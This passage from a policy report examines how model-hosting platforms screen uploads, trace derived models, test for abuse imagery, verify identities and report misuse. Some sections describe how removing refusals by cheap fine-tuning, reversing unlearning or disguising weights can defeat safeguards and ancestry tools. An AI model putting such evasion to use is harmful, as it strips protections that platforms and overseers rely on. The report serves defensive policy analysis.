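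DITTO takes about 20 times as long as PickleScan, but it could still keep up with uploads to Hugging Face, which receives roughly 2,000 new models a day. If those models contained Pickle files as often as the popular repositories did, DITTO could scan a day's uploads one after another in a little over two hours.

Platforms also need to tell users clearly what a scan has covered. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face ran several scanners and displayed the most severe result, which increased the number of false alarms. But when none of the scanners supported a file's format, Hugging Face labelled the file "Safe", even though the researchers had made it malicious. The study calls this a clear false negative. A "not scanned" label would have been more accurate and taken almost no effort.

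### Checking names, tags and sample images

A platform can start to learn what a model is for from the uploader's text and the pictures on the model's page. Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025) says that Civitai uses software to check each model's filenames, tags, other descriptive data and images for signs of minors, and that human moderators also review models. Civitai told Thorn that it had removed 282 models since joining the programme because they could produce child abuse material. It later restored 15 of them with added safeguards.

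Civitai says its image-checking software is 75% to 80% accurate on pictures from its on-site generator, but this figure does not separate missed images from false alarms. If the software flagged even a tenth of harmless pictures, the human reviewers who check its warnings would spend most of their time on false alarms.

These checks work best on uploaders who advertise openly, as many do so that people can find their models. The checks would probably miss a celebrity adapter that someone had renamed "Test model" and uploaded without pictures.

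Civitai also relies on users to report models that its screening misses. Someone who reports a model has to provide evidence that it produced a prohibited image. This protects uploaders from false accusations, but the image may be illegal to make or keep.

### Matching known files and tracing derivatives

Once a platform has identified a banned model, it can recognise exact copies by their hash. Civitai adds the models it removes to a list and automatically blocks anyone who uploads them again. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, uses a list from Thorn to block models confirmed as optimised for child abuse imagery.

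Hash matching is fast and almost never produces a false match, but it misses altered files. With a list of the models that Civitai deleted, Hugging Face could have found the copies on its site that 404 Media identified.

A platform can try to trace a model's ancestry. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but this is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a study that found more than 60% of models on the site have no documented parent.

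Their tool, also called modelDNA, relies on the fact that further training usually changes a model's numbers only slightly. It reads samples of these numbers from fixed positions and compares them with the same positions in 37 well-known base models. In one check, a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral had a similarity score of 0.998 with its parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. (Two identical models would score 1.)

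For a typical small language model, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. At that speed, three computers running continuously could keep up with Hugging Face's new uploads, and 100 could work through its existing 2.9 million models in about six weeks. Screening every model would take more computing than this, because the tool does not yet support every file format and some models are much larger.

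Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose developers had documented their parentage. It identified the right parent for all 13 models that counted towards the score and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The other two models were known to be difficult. The tool found no match for one with extra layers and gave no verdict on one in an unusual compressed format. These results are good, but the test was small, and the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3%.

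The tool can also estimate what went into a merged model, because most merging methods roughly average the parent models' weights. For a model made from three others in proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, the tool estimated 37%, 35% and 29%. However, someone had to supply the list of candidate models. The tool also did not certify that the model was a merge, partly because two of the parents were so similar.

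Ancestry tools cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model may learn many of the same abilities, but *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) does not count it as a descendant because it starts from fresh weights. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that disguising a model's weights may also defeat these tools.

A platform also needs to know how closely two models are related. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes models with independent origins, models from the same series and models that share a base. Two models from one company's series may resemble each other because they were trained in the same way, even if neither was derived from the other, so a platform should not treat their resemblance as proof that an uploader altered a banned model.

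Most derivatives of a capable model are harmless, so even a correct match does not show that a derivative is dangerous. Matching is more useful for deciding which uploads to test.

### Testing what a model does

In a behavioural test, the platform runs a model on a set of prompts and checks the answers or images it produces. This gives the most direct evidence of what the model does, but only for the prompts tested.

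Civitai told Thorn in 2025 that it did not test new models for their ability to produce child abuse material before hosting them. It blamed a lack of automated tests and computing power, and acknowledged that harmful models might stay online longer as a result. It had experimented with running models on fixed prompts and using software to check the images, and hoped to launch a trial version that year.

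Hosted apps are easier to test because they are ready to run. Bouchaud and Faddoul built a prototype for Hugging Face's Spaces that tests whether an app can undress the person in a picture. They propose using one program to check whether the result is sexual and another to check whether the face still matches the original. The face check is necessary because the result could be a sexual image of someone who doesn't exist, which has no victim to identify.

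Hugging Face could probably test most Spaces automatically, although some people had objected that it couldn't because each one runs its author's own code. Bouchaud and Faddoul replied that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit that lets other software operate nearly any app built with it. They give no error rates for their prototype. They say the method would miss apps that create sexual images of celebrities without an uploaded photograph, and could miss sexualised pictures in which the person stays dressed.

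Hugging Face could test more Spaces than outsiders can, because it also runs the private and gated Spaces that Bouchaud and Semenzin left out of their July audit. In her letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee, Senator Hassan asked what review and approval an image-editing Space had gone through before the public could use it.

An adapter is harder to test because it does nothing by itself. The tester has to combine it with a base model, and the result depends on the base model chosen. An adapter made to depict a particular woman might produce only ordinary portraits with a base model that never learned to draw nudity, but sexual images of her with one trained on pornography. A platform that tested only the first combination would wrongly conclude that the adapter was safe.

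The uploader usually names a suitable base model, and the platform could test the adapter with that model and a few other popular ones. The tests should include any trigger words the uploader recommends, since some adapters have little effect without them. The platform could not test every combination, because users can also run adapters together, and ten adapters make 45 possible pairs even with a single base model.

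### Testing for child abuse imagery

Testing whether a model can generate child abuse imagery creates a legal problem, because if it can, the test produces an illegal image. In the letter *Crime and Policing Bill*, UK Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from such tests or faced significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not check whether their safeguards worked.

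Since June 29, 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed ministers to make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. The tests can cover child abuse material, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Ministers must make the regulations and then approve testers before anyone is protected, and they can attach conditions and charge fees.

In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK government's AI Security Institute says it expects ministers to authorise only a small number of organisations. It mentions developers and charities as examples, but the Act does not exclude hosting platforms. A British authorisation would not protect Hugging Face or Civitai from prosecution in the US, so they would still need to choose carefully where to run the tests.

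An authorised organisation could confirm once that an adapter produces child abuse imagery and share the file's hash. Platforms could then block the file without running the adapter or generating any imagery themselves.

The Act also contains the offence for child abuse tools that the government proposed in 2025, though this part did not take effect when the Act became law. A platform that stores a user's file would not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly after finding out. This gives platforms only a weak reason not to check files, because a platform that finds such a tool can keep its protection by deleting it quickly.

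Researchers have also developed tests that produce no images. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a method that adds an adapter to its base model, feeds in random noise and measures how the model's internal activity changes. The researchers tested it on adapters they trained themselves, adapters from public platforms and illegal adapters they accessed through authorised organisations. They report that it reliably detected adapters specialised for child abuse imagery.

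*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect adapters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without running the model. The researchers, who work at AISI, look for the strongest change that an adapter makes to its base model. They tested the idea on harmless adapters by trying to identify the age of the people in the training pictures. The method worked across different base models, so a platform would not have to test each combination.

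The noise test has better evidence behind it, because its developers tried it on real illegal adapters. A platform that relied on age alone would flag some lawful models, such as adapters trained on innocent pictures of children. *Evaluation without Generation* also found that its method was less easily misled by superficial differences in training than methods that looked only at the weights. But a method that only reads a file would need less computation, so a platform could run it on every upload and save the noise test for adapters that this first check flagged.

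On December 17, 2025, AISI and Thorn published a safety protocol for developers and hosting platforms (Thorn, 2025). It recommends ways for platforms to monitor misuse, control access and respond to problems. AISI warns that checking base models before release cannot fully prevent misuse, because people can adapt the models afterwards.

### Abilities that appear after further training

A behavioural test shows what a model does when the platform receives it, but anyone who downloads the weights can train it further. For example, a language model may contain information about how to attack a computer but refuse to give it. A tester who looked only at the model's answers would rate it as safe, but the information would still be there after someone trained the model to stop refusing.

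Developers have tried to remove dangerous knowledge from models with a technique called unlearning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that this tends to hide knowledge instead of erasing it. Researchers have reversed the effects of some of the best methods by training a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. The model could not have relearned the knowledge from those examples, so it must have retained it. Even if unlearning works, a user may be able to supply the missing information in a prompt.

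Other methods try to make safeguards harder to remove. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best tamper-resistant unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, each of which slightly adjusts the model's numbers. Some models have withstood thousands of steps. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that this much training may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Such safeguards might deter a casual user, but not a criminal group.

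A better test is to train the model for harmful tasks, as an attacker would, and then measure what it can do. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models and reported that the altered versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Open Technical Problems* identified no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

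The results of these tests depend on the training data, the method and how long the tester keeps trying, and a real attacker may be more skilled or patient than the tester. The Singapore Consensus says it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst possible behaviour.

No platform could thoroughly test 2,000 uploads a day. The developer of a capable base model needs to run such a test only once, and a platform could ask for the results before hosting the model. The results would also give the platform some information about later derivatives, because a thorough test estimates what other people could achieve by training the model further.

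### How many warnings would be right?

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real platform.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploaded models are dangerous, and a test flags 95% of the dangerous models and 2% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 dangerous models and 1,998 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

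Now suppose the platform tests only the 1,000 most capable uploads, and 1 in 20 of these is dangerous. About 71% of the models that the same test flags would then be dangerous.

| | Test every upload | Test only high-capability uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads tested | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous models tested | 100 | 50 |
| Dangerous models flagged (average) | 95 | 47.5 |
| Harmless models flagged (average) | 1,998 | 19 |
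| Share of warnings that are right | 4.5% | 71% |

The second group contains a larger share of dangerous models, but the test is no better. The share of dangerous files also explains PickleScan's results on the 706 Hugging Face files that Qin and colleagues checked by hand. None was malicious, so all 177 of PickleScan's warnings about them were false alarms.

False alarms would be a bigger problem for tests whose results take longer to review. If the platform in the example received 2,000 uploads a day, its test would flag about 42 of them. Three full-time employees could handle these if each took half an hour to review. That might be enough time to check whether an adapter makes sexual images of a real person, but an expert may need several days to judge whether a language model could help with a serious cyberattack.

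The cost of testing also depends on how thorough the tests are. If each test took an hour on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, testing 2,000 models a day would cost about $2.2 million a year, or 1.5% of Hugging Face's revenue. The largest models need several chips, and a test that includes hostile training takes much longer.

These differences in cost are the main argument for tiered screening. A platform could scan every file, compare it with known banned models and check its description. It could then run a short behavioural test on uploads that show a warning sign, and save the most expensive tests for highly capable new base models and derivatives that add something important to them.

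Testing every upload in stages can also catch more dangerous models than testing only a small group chosen at the start. Suppose the platform in the example tested all 100,000 uploads, then gave the 2,093 flagged models a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, about 90 dangerous and 40 harmless models would fail both, so about 69% of the final warnings would be right. The platform would also catch nearly twice as many dangerous models as it would by testing only the high-capability group. However, real tests often make the same mistakes, so the second test would probably help less.

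### What would tiers miss?

If the 1,000 high-capability uploads in the example came from the same 100,000, the platform would never test the other 50 dangerous models. This may be acceptable if those 50 are much less harmful than the ones it does test, but capability is a poor guide to some harms. For example, a small adapter that makes sexual images of one woman needs no advanced abilities. For image models, a platform would do better to look for signs that an upload depicts a real person.

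The system also depends on putting each upload in the right tier. An uploader may lie about which model they started from, and ancestry tools will miss a distilled model. A platform could catch some of these cases by running a quick test of general ability and reviewing any model that performs far better than its description suggests.

A platform could also wait to test a model until it reaches a certain number of downloads, which would concentrate effort on the models people use most. But a model that helps a few skilled attackers can do a lot of damage without becoming popular, and by the time the platform tests a popular one, thousands of people may already have a copy.

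Uploaders can also change a repository after the platform has approved it, so the platform would need to repeat the relevant checks when the model file changes, but not when someone corrects a spelling mistake in the description.

When a screening result is uncertain, a platform can let people use the model on its own servers without letting them download it. Civitai told Thorn that it restricts some models to its own image generator, where it can filter what they produce. Hugging Face could do the same with a doubtful model, but it would have to pay for the computing power or charge users for it.

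## Whose identity should a platform verify?

Identity checks make most sense for people who earn money on a platform or run its most capable models on the platform's computers. Checking everyone who downloads a model would burden millions of people, and any of them could still pass the file on. Checks on uploaders are easier to justify, at least for risky kinds of model. But a large experiment with firms that set up companies suggests that many intermediaries won't ask for identification unless someone supervises them.

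### What would a check deter?

A banned uploader can usually return with a new email address. If the platform verified who was behind each account, its bans would be harder to evade and victims would have someone to sue. A few thousand checks could have covered every maker of "Celebrity" models on Civitai. But checks would burden hobbyists and researchers who have good reasons to publish under a pseudonym. An uploader could also avoid them by paying someone else to upload the file or by using an archive that doesn't verify identity.

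Identity checks on downloaders would mostly deter casual users who don't want their names connected to a deepfake tool. Anyone more determined could get a copy from a friend. The checks would also be expensive. If each one cost $1, checking Hugging Face's 18 million users would cost $18 million, or 12% of its yearly revenue, while checking 3,000 uploaders would cost $3,000. Many downloads are also made by software that fetches a model automatically, with no person present to identify.

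Users of hosted inference send every request through the platform, so a platform that verifies their identity can link a harmful request to a person and refuse that person's next one. Someone who wants to make a fake nude image of a classmate may hesitate if the platform knows their name. However, the platform could also link names to everything else users write. Users could get around the check by buying a verified account or, if the model is small enough, by running it on their own computer.

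People who earn money on a platform are the easiest to check, because they need a way to get paid. A platform could require the name on the bank account to match the name on an identity document. If it pays creators in its own currency, as Civitai does with Buzz, it could check them when they first cash out. This would burden few hobbyists, but sellers could sell outside the platform instead. The group of linked models that advertised custom work through a price list shows how easy this is.

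### From an email address to a stated purpose

Platforms can choose from several levels of checking.

| Check | What the platform learns | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed email address | Someone can read messages sent there | Open a free email account |
| Phone number or payment card | A phone company or bank may know the person | Use a rented number or prepaid card |
| Identity document and live photo | The person's legal name | Use a forged document or pay someone to pass the check |
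| Proof of employer or university | An organisation knows the person | Misuse a real affiliation |
| Stated purpose | What the person claims to want | Lie |

Proof of identity mainly helps investigators find people after they cause harm, and it deters those who are afraid of being found. It doesn't show what someone intends to do. The people who ordered chemicals for the Manchester bomber used their own names.

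A stated purpose is useful only if someone can compare it with other evidence, as chemical sellers and DNA companies do. A platform could do this for a model that designs viral proteins, but it could hardly do so for a general language model.

### What does gating check?

Hugging Face leaves gating off by default. If an author turns it on, the platform approves access requests automatically unless the author chooses to review them by hand. An automatic gate therefore keeps out only people unwilling to log in and share their contact details.

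According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, model authors who review access requests can reject a user or withdraw access later, though withdrawal only stops new downloads. The author, who may be a volunteer, also has to judge whether the user's answers are true. Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations, so approval does not mean that a university or company has agreed to supervise the user.

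Some developers of biological models manage access more strictly. In November 2024, Google DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. To get the weights, researchers must apply through a form and accept a ban on commercial use, and the company grants access at its discretion. EvolutionaryScale released the smallest version of ESM3, a protein design model, through a gated page on Hugging Face in 2024, but offered the larger versions only on its own servers. Commercial interests probably explain part of both arrangements. EvolutionaryScale's approach gives more lasting control than Google DeepMind's, because users of the most capable versions never receive a file they could share.

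### Does an unpaid uploader count as a trader?

Since February 17, 2024, Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act has required some platforms to identify the businesses that sell through them, according to Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Before offering anything to consumers, a trader must give the platform its contact details, payment account details and a copy of an identity document. It must also provide its trade register number, if it has one, and promise to offer only lawful products.

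The platform must make "best efforts" to assess whether the information is reliable, for example by consulting a public register. Under the text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union, this should not involve "excessive or costly online fact-finding exercises". If a trader doesn't correct false information, the platform must suspend the trader. The platform must also show users the trader's name, address, phone number and email address, which could put an individual creator at risk of harassment.

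Article 30 applies only where consumers can conclude contracts with traders through the platform. A trader is a person or company acting for purposes related to their "trade, business, craft or profession", according to Prighter's *General Provisions*. The number of uploads does not by itself determine whether someone is a trader. In *Judgment in Case C-105/17* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that having eight sales advertisements online at once did not automatically make a Bulgarian woman a trader. National courts must look at factors such as whether the sales were organised, regular and for profit. The case concerned a different consumer law, but its definition of a trader is very similar.

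Someone who uploads free adapters as a hobby is probably not a trader, even after hundreds of uploads. A creator who regularly earns money from them might be, and so might a company that gives away a model to attract customers. It is still doubtful that Article 30 would cover them. If users pay the platform and the platform pays the creator, users may have no contract with the creator. Article 29 also exempts small companies, which would probably have included Civitai when it reportedly had fewer than ten employees.

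App stores provide examples of these checks. According to Apple's *App Store Connect Help*, traders must confirm their phone number and upload a document that proves their business name and address. Google's *Trader/Non-Trader developer identification*, which concerns an earlier EU consumer law, explains that Chrome Web Store developers may have to declare whether they are traders. A dishonest developer could make a false declaration.

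### Consent from the person in the picture

When a model depicts a real person, whether that person consented matters more than the uploader's name. A recent EU ruling may require some platforms to check for this consent. The case began in 2018, when an unknown person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace claiming that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The marketplace removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

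In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a marketplace shared responsibility for the personal data in its advertisements. The marketplace must identify advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them and verify that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent. Otherwise it must normally refuse to publish. The Court also decided that a marketplace can't avoid these duties by relying on the EU's older liability protection for hosts.

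Although the case did not involve AI models, EU courts could extend its reasoning to a model page with realistic sexual images of a named woman, which raises a similar problem. A platform could ask the person depicted to confirm their consent with a live photo. This would stop most uploaders who copied pictures from Instagram, although they could still hide whom the model depicts.

### The US proposal for cloud companies

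On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud computing companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed a 2021 executive order on foreign cyberattacks. It covered "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out computing power on which customers can run their own software.

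The duties would also apply to foreign companies that resell American cloud services, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). The Commerce Secretary could grant exemptions or restrict customers from certain countries. Companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Companies would have a year after the rule became final to set up their identification programmes (Mondaq, 2024).

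Industry groups objected to the proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that its definition of covered services had no "coherent and rational scope" and that companies could not tell what a "risk-based" identification programme would require. Companies would also have to check their American customers, because they cannot otherwise know which customers are foreign.

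The department does not appear to have finalised the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, though the entry carries a warning that its text may be out of date. Even a final rule would probably not have covered ordinary model downloads, but it might have covered the computing power that Hugging Face rents out, because customers can run their own code on it.

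### What do AI companies check?

Some AI companies introduced identity checks without waiting for a law. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification*, the company is introducing them for "a few use cases", including access to certain capabilities. An outside company, Persona, carries out the checks. Individual users need a phone and a physical photo ID.

OpenAI's programme for security professionals, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak Access, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individuals must pass a government ID check and other identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since September 1, 2026, they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, and those without one return to standard access. The passkey makes it harder to steal a verified account or sell its password, which matters because some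 attackers buy resold access to models.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* requires organisations to identify themselves and describe their professional use. OpenAI does not expect this to prevent all misuse, and relies on it alongside its other safeguards. It has not published figures on how much misuse these checks have prevented.

There is some evidence that weaker restrictions did not work. Osawa reports in *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Chinese technology companies had been using Anthropic's models despite its official restrictions, and that the new ID checks might change this.

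A hosting platform could copy these checks for the models it runs. They would be less effective than at Anthropic or OpenAI, because a user who refused to show a passport could download the same model and run it elsewhere. Running the largest models elsewhere would still take money and some skill.

### Do intermediaries carry out identity checks?

The best evidence comes from Global Shell Games, an experiment on the firms that set up companies for other people. Criminals can use a shell company, which has no real business, to hide who owns their money. The standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that fights money laundering, require that authorities be able to find a company's real owner. Authorities can do this only if the firm that sets up the company asks customers who they are.

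*Global Shell Games* (Sharman, 2014) describes an experiment in which researchers posed as 21 invented consultants from different countries. They emailed firms to request a shell company and ask which identity documents they would need. The researchers randomly varied which customer profile each firm saw. Some customers looked harmless, while others resembled corrupt officials or people who might finance terrorism. The firms did not know they were part of an experiment.

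*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the results of two rounds of emails. The first round, in 2010–11, involved more than 7,000 emails to almost 3,800 firms, and the second, in 2020–21, about 5,400 emails.

| Response to the email | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Offer that required a certified identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
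| Offer that required an uncertified copy | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offer that required no photo identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 22% of the firms' replies offered a company without asking for photo identification, compared with about a quarter in the second. A customer who wanted an untraceable company would have had to approach an average of 11 firms in the first round and 10 in the second. These results give little sign that a decade of stricter rules improved compliance. They don't show that it got worse either, because the difference is small and the researchers searched for firms more thoroughly the second time.

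Firms also paid little attention to warning signs. Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* gives first-round results for firms outside the US. These firms made an offer without requiring identification in 8.7% of cases when the customer was low-risk, and in 8.9% when the customer seemed connected to corruption. The share fell to 5.4% for customers with a possible link to terrorism, but mainly because more firms ignored the email. Among firms that replied, 13% still required no identification, compared with 16% for the low-risk customer.

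Firms in tax havens asked for identification more often than firms in rich countries. Customers had to approach more than 25 firms in tax havens to find one that would ask for no identification, but only about 10 in wealthy OECD countries. Findley and colleagues suggest that international pressure on tax havens may explain the difference. In the US, 274 of the 660 replies offered a company without asking for identification.

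A country's formal rating was a poor guide to what its firms did. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared the responses to 2,161 of the emails with FATF's assessments of national law. Ratings on two of the three relevant standards explained almost none of the variation between firms, and the rating on the third explained less than 4%.

The experiment has limits as evidence about hosting platforms. It measured offers, so some firms might still have asked for documents before completing a sale. Many countries did not regulate these firms at all, so some firms that skipped the check were not breaking a national law. The researchers found the firms through web searches, and a small firm may behave differently from a platform with millions of users and a reputation to protect.

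Still, a customer needed only one careless firm, just as someone looking for a banned model needs only one careless platform. A regulator could test platforms the same way, by sending uploaders with false details and counting how many get through. It should also test whether platforms verify the answers they receive. Findley and colleagues note that the UK's company register had an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ living in "Heaven" when it asked for owners' names without requiring proof.

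### Who would lose access?

Identity checks exclude some honest people. Hundreds of millions of people, mostly in poorer countries, have no official identity document. Others have a document that the checking company doesn't accept. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, for example, rules out student cards, temporary paper documents and mobile driver's licences. The technology can also cause problems. A UK government report found gaps in how identity companies test their systems on different groups of people and in the alternatives they offer to biometric checks, according to *UK digital ID providers improve accessibility, but biometric alternatives lag* (McConvey, 2026).

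A platform that asks for nationality may also turn away people it could legally serve. US export rules don't cover published model weights, so a student in Iran needs no export licence to download an open model. But once a company knows where its users live, refusing everyone from a sanctioned country may seem safer than checking what the law allows.

Some rejected users have no way to find out what went wrong. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart asked Meta to reconsider a request for SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in pictures. The applicant described a robotics project at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which has been on the US Entity List since 2020. That may explain the rejection, but the applicant apparently received no reason. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, liangzi001 offered further proof of identity but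 could not submit a corrected application.

OpenAI's programme has had similar complaints. According to a support reply to a rejected user in the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, staff could neither override nor explain the result, and the programme allowed no retries or appeals. A few complaints don't show how often this happens, but a security researcher who loses access to a model after a mistaken check needs a way to have the mistake corrected.

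Anonymity also protects people who publish models. Someone who uploads a tool for satirising a head of state has reason to fear that a government could demand the platform's identity records or a hacker could steal them. A platform could let uploaders publish under a pseudonym while keeping their legal names private, but this would protect them only as long as the records stayed secure.

### Can a platform check less and still learn enough?

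Platforms could reduce these burdens by verifying identity only for activities above a set level of risk. For example, someone could download ordinary models with just an email address, but would need to prove their identity before uploading an adapter that reproduces a real person's likeness or using a highly capable hacking model on the platform's servers. Most people would then never have to show an identity document. As with tiered screening, though, an uploader could mislabel an adapter to avoid the check.

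Another company could verify people on the platform's behalf. *SOLO pilots reusable identity verification across US banks* (Kimery, 2026) describes a trial in which customers can reuse one bank's identity check at another through a standardised certificate. If platforms could accept such certificates, they would not need to store copies of passports. However, one verification company would hold information about many people, and a mistake there could lock someone out of several platforms at once.

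Digital credentials could reveal even less. For instance, a university could confirm that someone is a biology researcher and put a signed credential on their phone. When the researcher requests a model, the phone would prove that they hold a valid credential from the university without revealing their name. The platform could also receive a code unique to that person and site, which would let it ban them without knowing who they are.

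Parts of this system already exist. US regulators have confirmed that banks may accept mobile driver's licences and other government-issued digital credentials (Kimery, 2026, *Federal regulators say mDLs can be used for bank identity checks*). *AI fraud accelerates US' shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reports that AI-assisted fraud and large data breaches have exposed the limits of checking documents, and that US officials and Congress are promoting cryptographic alternatives. A forger may fool a camera with a fake passport photo but can't produce a government's digital signature without its secret key.

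These credentials work best for simple facts such as age. It is harder to find someone to certify that a person is a trustworthy security researcher, particularly if that person works alone or in a country without a recognised issuer. The owner could also lend the phone to a friend. And if the platform never learns a user's name, it can cut the user off but can't identify them to the police.

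## What should a platform report, and to whom?

A hosting platform should send the authorities a small number of detailed reports about people who appear to be committing or planning serious crimes. It should also tell other platforms which models it has removed, report serious incidents to a regulator and publish yearly totals. Experience with reporting child abuse images and money laundering suggests that more reports are not always better. If a company risks a heavy fine for each case it misses, it may report so much that investigators can't find the important cases.

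### Four kinds of report

No law requires all four reports from hosting platforms. The version below is a proposal that borrows from the nearest existing duties.

| Report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Content | Nearest existing duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious user or upload | Specific evidence of a serious crime | 24 hours after staff conclude that it is suspicious, or at once if someone is in danger | Police or a specialist clearing house | Account details, file, evidence and reasons | US reports of child abuse material, EU explosives rules |
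| Removed model | Staff confirm that the model breaks a rule the platforms share | 24 hours after removal | Other platforms | Hash, reason, who confirmed it and any appeal | None, only voluntary lists of image hashes |
| Serious incident | A hosted model contributes to serious harm, or an intruder alters hosted files | 72 hours for a first notice, 15 days for details | Regulator | What happened, which models, how many downloads and what the platform did | EU rules on data breaches, California's SB 53 |
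| Aggregate figures | End of the year | Two months later | Public | Removals, reports, appeals and errors | EU Digital Services Act |

The 24-hour deadline follows the EU's explosives rules, and 72 hours is the EU's normal deadline for reporting a personal data breach to regulators. Such a deadline seems feasible, since Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) in the same week it detected an intrusion.

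SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. It does not cover a platform that only hosts such a model, even though the platform may be the first to learn that someone has tampered with a copy.

### What makes a download suspicious?

A download on its own is rarely suspicious, because a criminal and a security researcher would each need only one copy of a model. Even a thousand downloads from one internet address may come from a university or an automated program. Platforms should therefore normally base suspicion on uploads, requests to hosted models and what people write on the site.

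| Signal | Possible innocent explanation | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| An account keeps uploading a model the platform removed | The uploader thinks the removal was a mistake | Explain how to appeal, and report the account if the model itself is criminal |
| A page advertises a criminal use | It is a joke or a security demonstration | Have staff review it, and report it if the offer looks genuine |
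| Several accounts share files, payment details or a price list | They belong to one company or club | Investigate the accounts together |
| Someone requests a sexual model of a private person | That person agreed to it | Ask for proof of consent, and look for signs of blackmail or harassment |
| Someone asks a hosted model to sexualise a child | The software misjudged the person's age | Block the request, have staff check it quickly and report it if they confirm it |

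Context can matter more than a single file. Transformer found a video model of an actress on Hugging Face. Its file name did not mention pornography, but the uploader had stored it in a folder with many models clearly intended for pornography, and its description referred to a film released when she was 15. Software that checked only the file name would have missed these signs.

An "uncensored" tag alone should not justify a report, since many people who make such models have done nothing illegal. But the tag could be one reason to look more closely at an account that also advertises ransomware.

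### What happens to 21 million reports a year?

The CyberTipline is the largest reporting system for online platforms. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit, runs it and passes reports to the police. US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual exploitation once they have actual knowledge of it. But as Coffren (2025) told the Senate Judiciary Committee, the law does not require them to look for it, to remove what they have reported or to send useful information in time.

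The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. That is about 58,000 a day, while EU authorities received 324 reports about drug precursors in all of 2023. NCMEC classed more than 18.8 million reports as referrals, which normally give police the user's details, the images and a possible location. It classed 4.5 million as "informational" because they lacked information or concerned images that many people had already reported.

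The police could in principle act on roughly four in five reports. The two categories add up to more than the total, perhaps because some reports went to several countries. In more than 10% of the companies' reports, NCMEC could not work out where the offence had happened. It marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger.

Far fewer reports lead to an arrest. Techdirt cites estimates of 5% to 7.6% for US reports, from a 2024 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory. That is still many arrests, and several reports may concern the same person. But the researchers also found that police often couldn't tell which reports to investigate first.

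*Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes problems with the reports that police receive, based on interviews with 66 people at platforms, police forces, NCMEC and civil society groups. An officer may get two reports that each contain one decades-old image and a probably fake name. Most such reports lead nowhere, but occasionally the uploader is abusing a child. Some platforms leave out the IP address that would help identify the uploader. Others don't tick the box that marks an image as a widely shared meme, so officers have to open and close the same case hundreds of times a year.

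AI companies have added to the problem. In 2025 Amazon scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before training its models, and sent NCMEC 1,098,047 reports of possible child abuse material. Human reviewers later found that only 4,376 of these (0.4%) were correct, and Amazon withdrew the rest. The false alarms made up about one in twenty of all CyberTipline reports that year. Amazon had scanned so many files that wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of them was enough to produce this many false reports.

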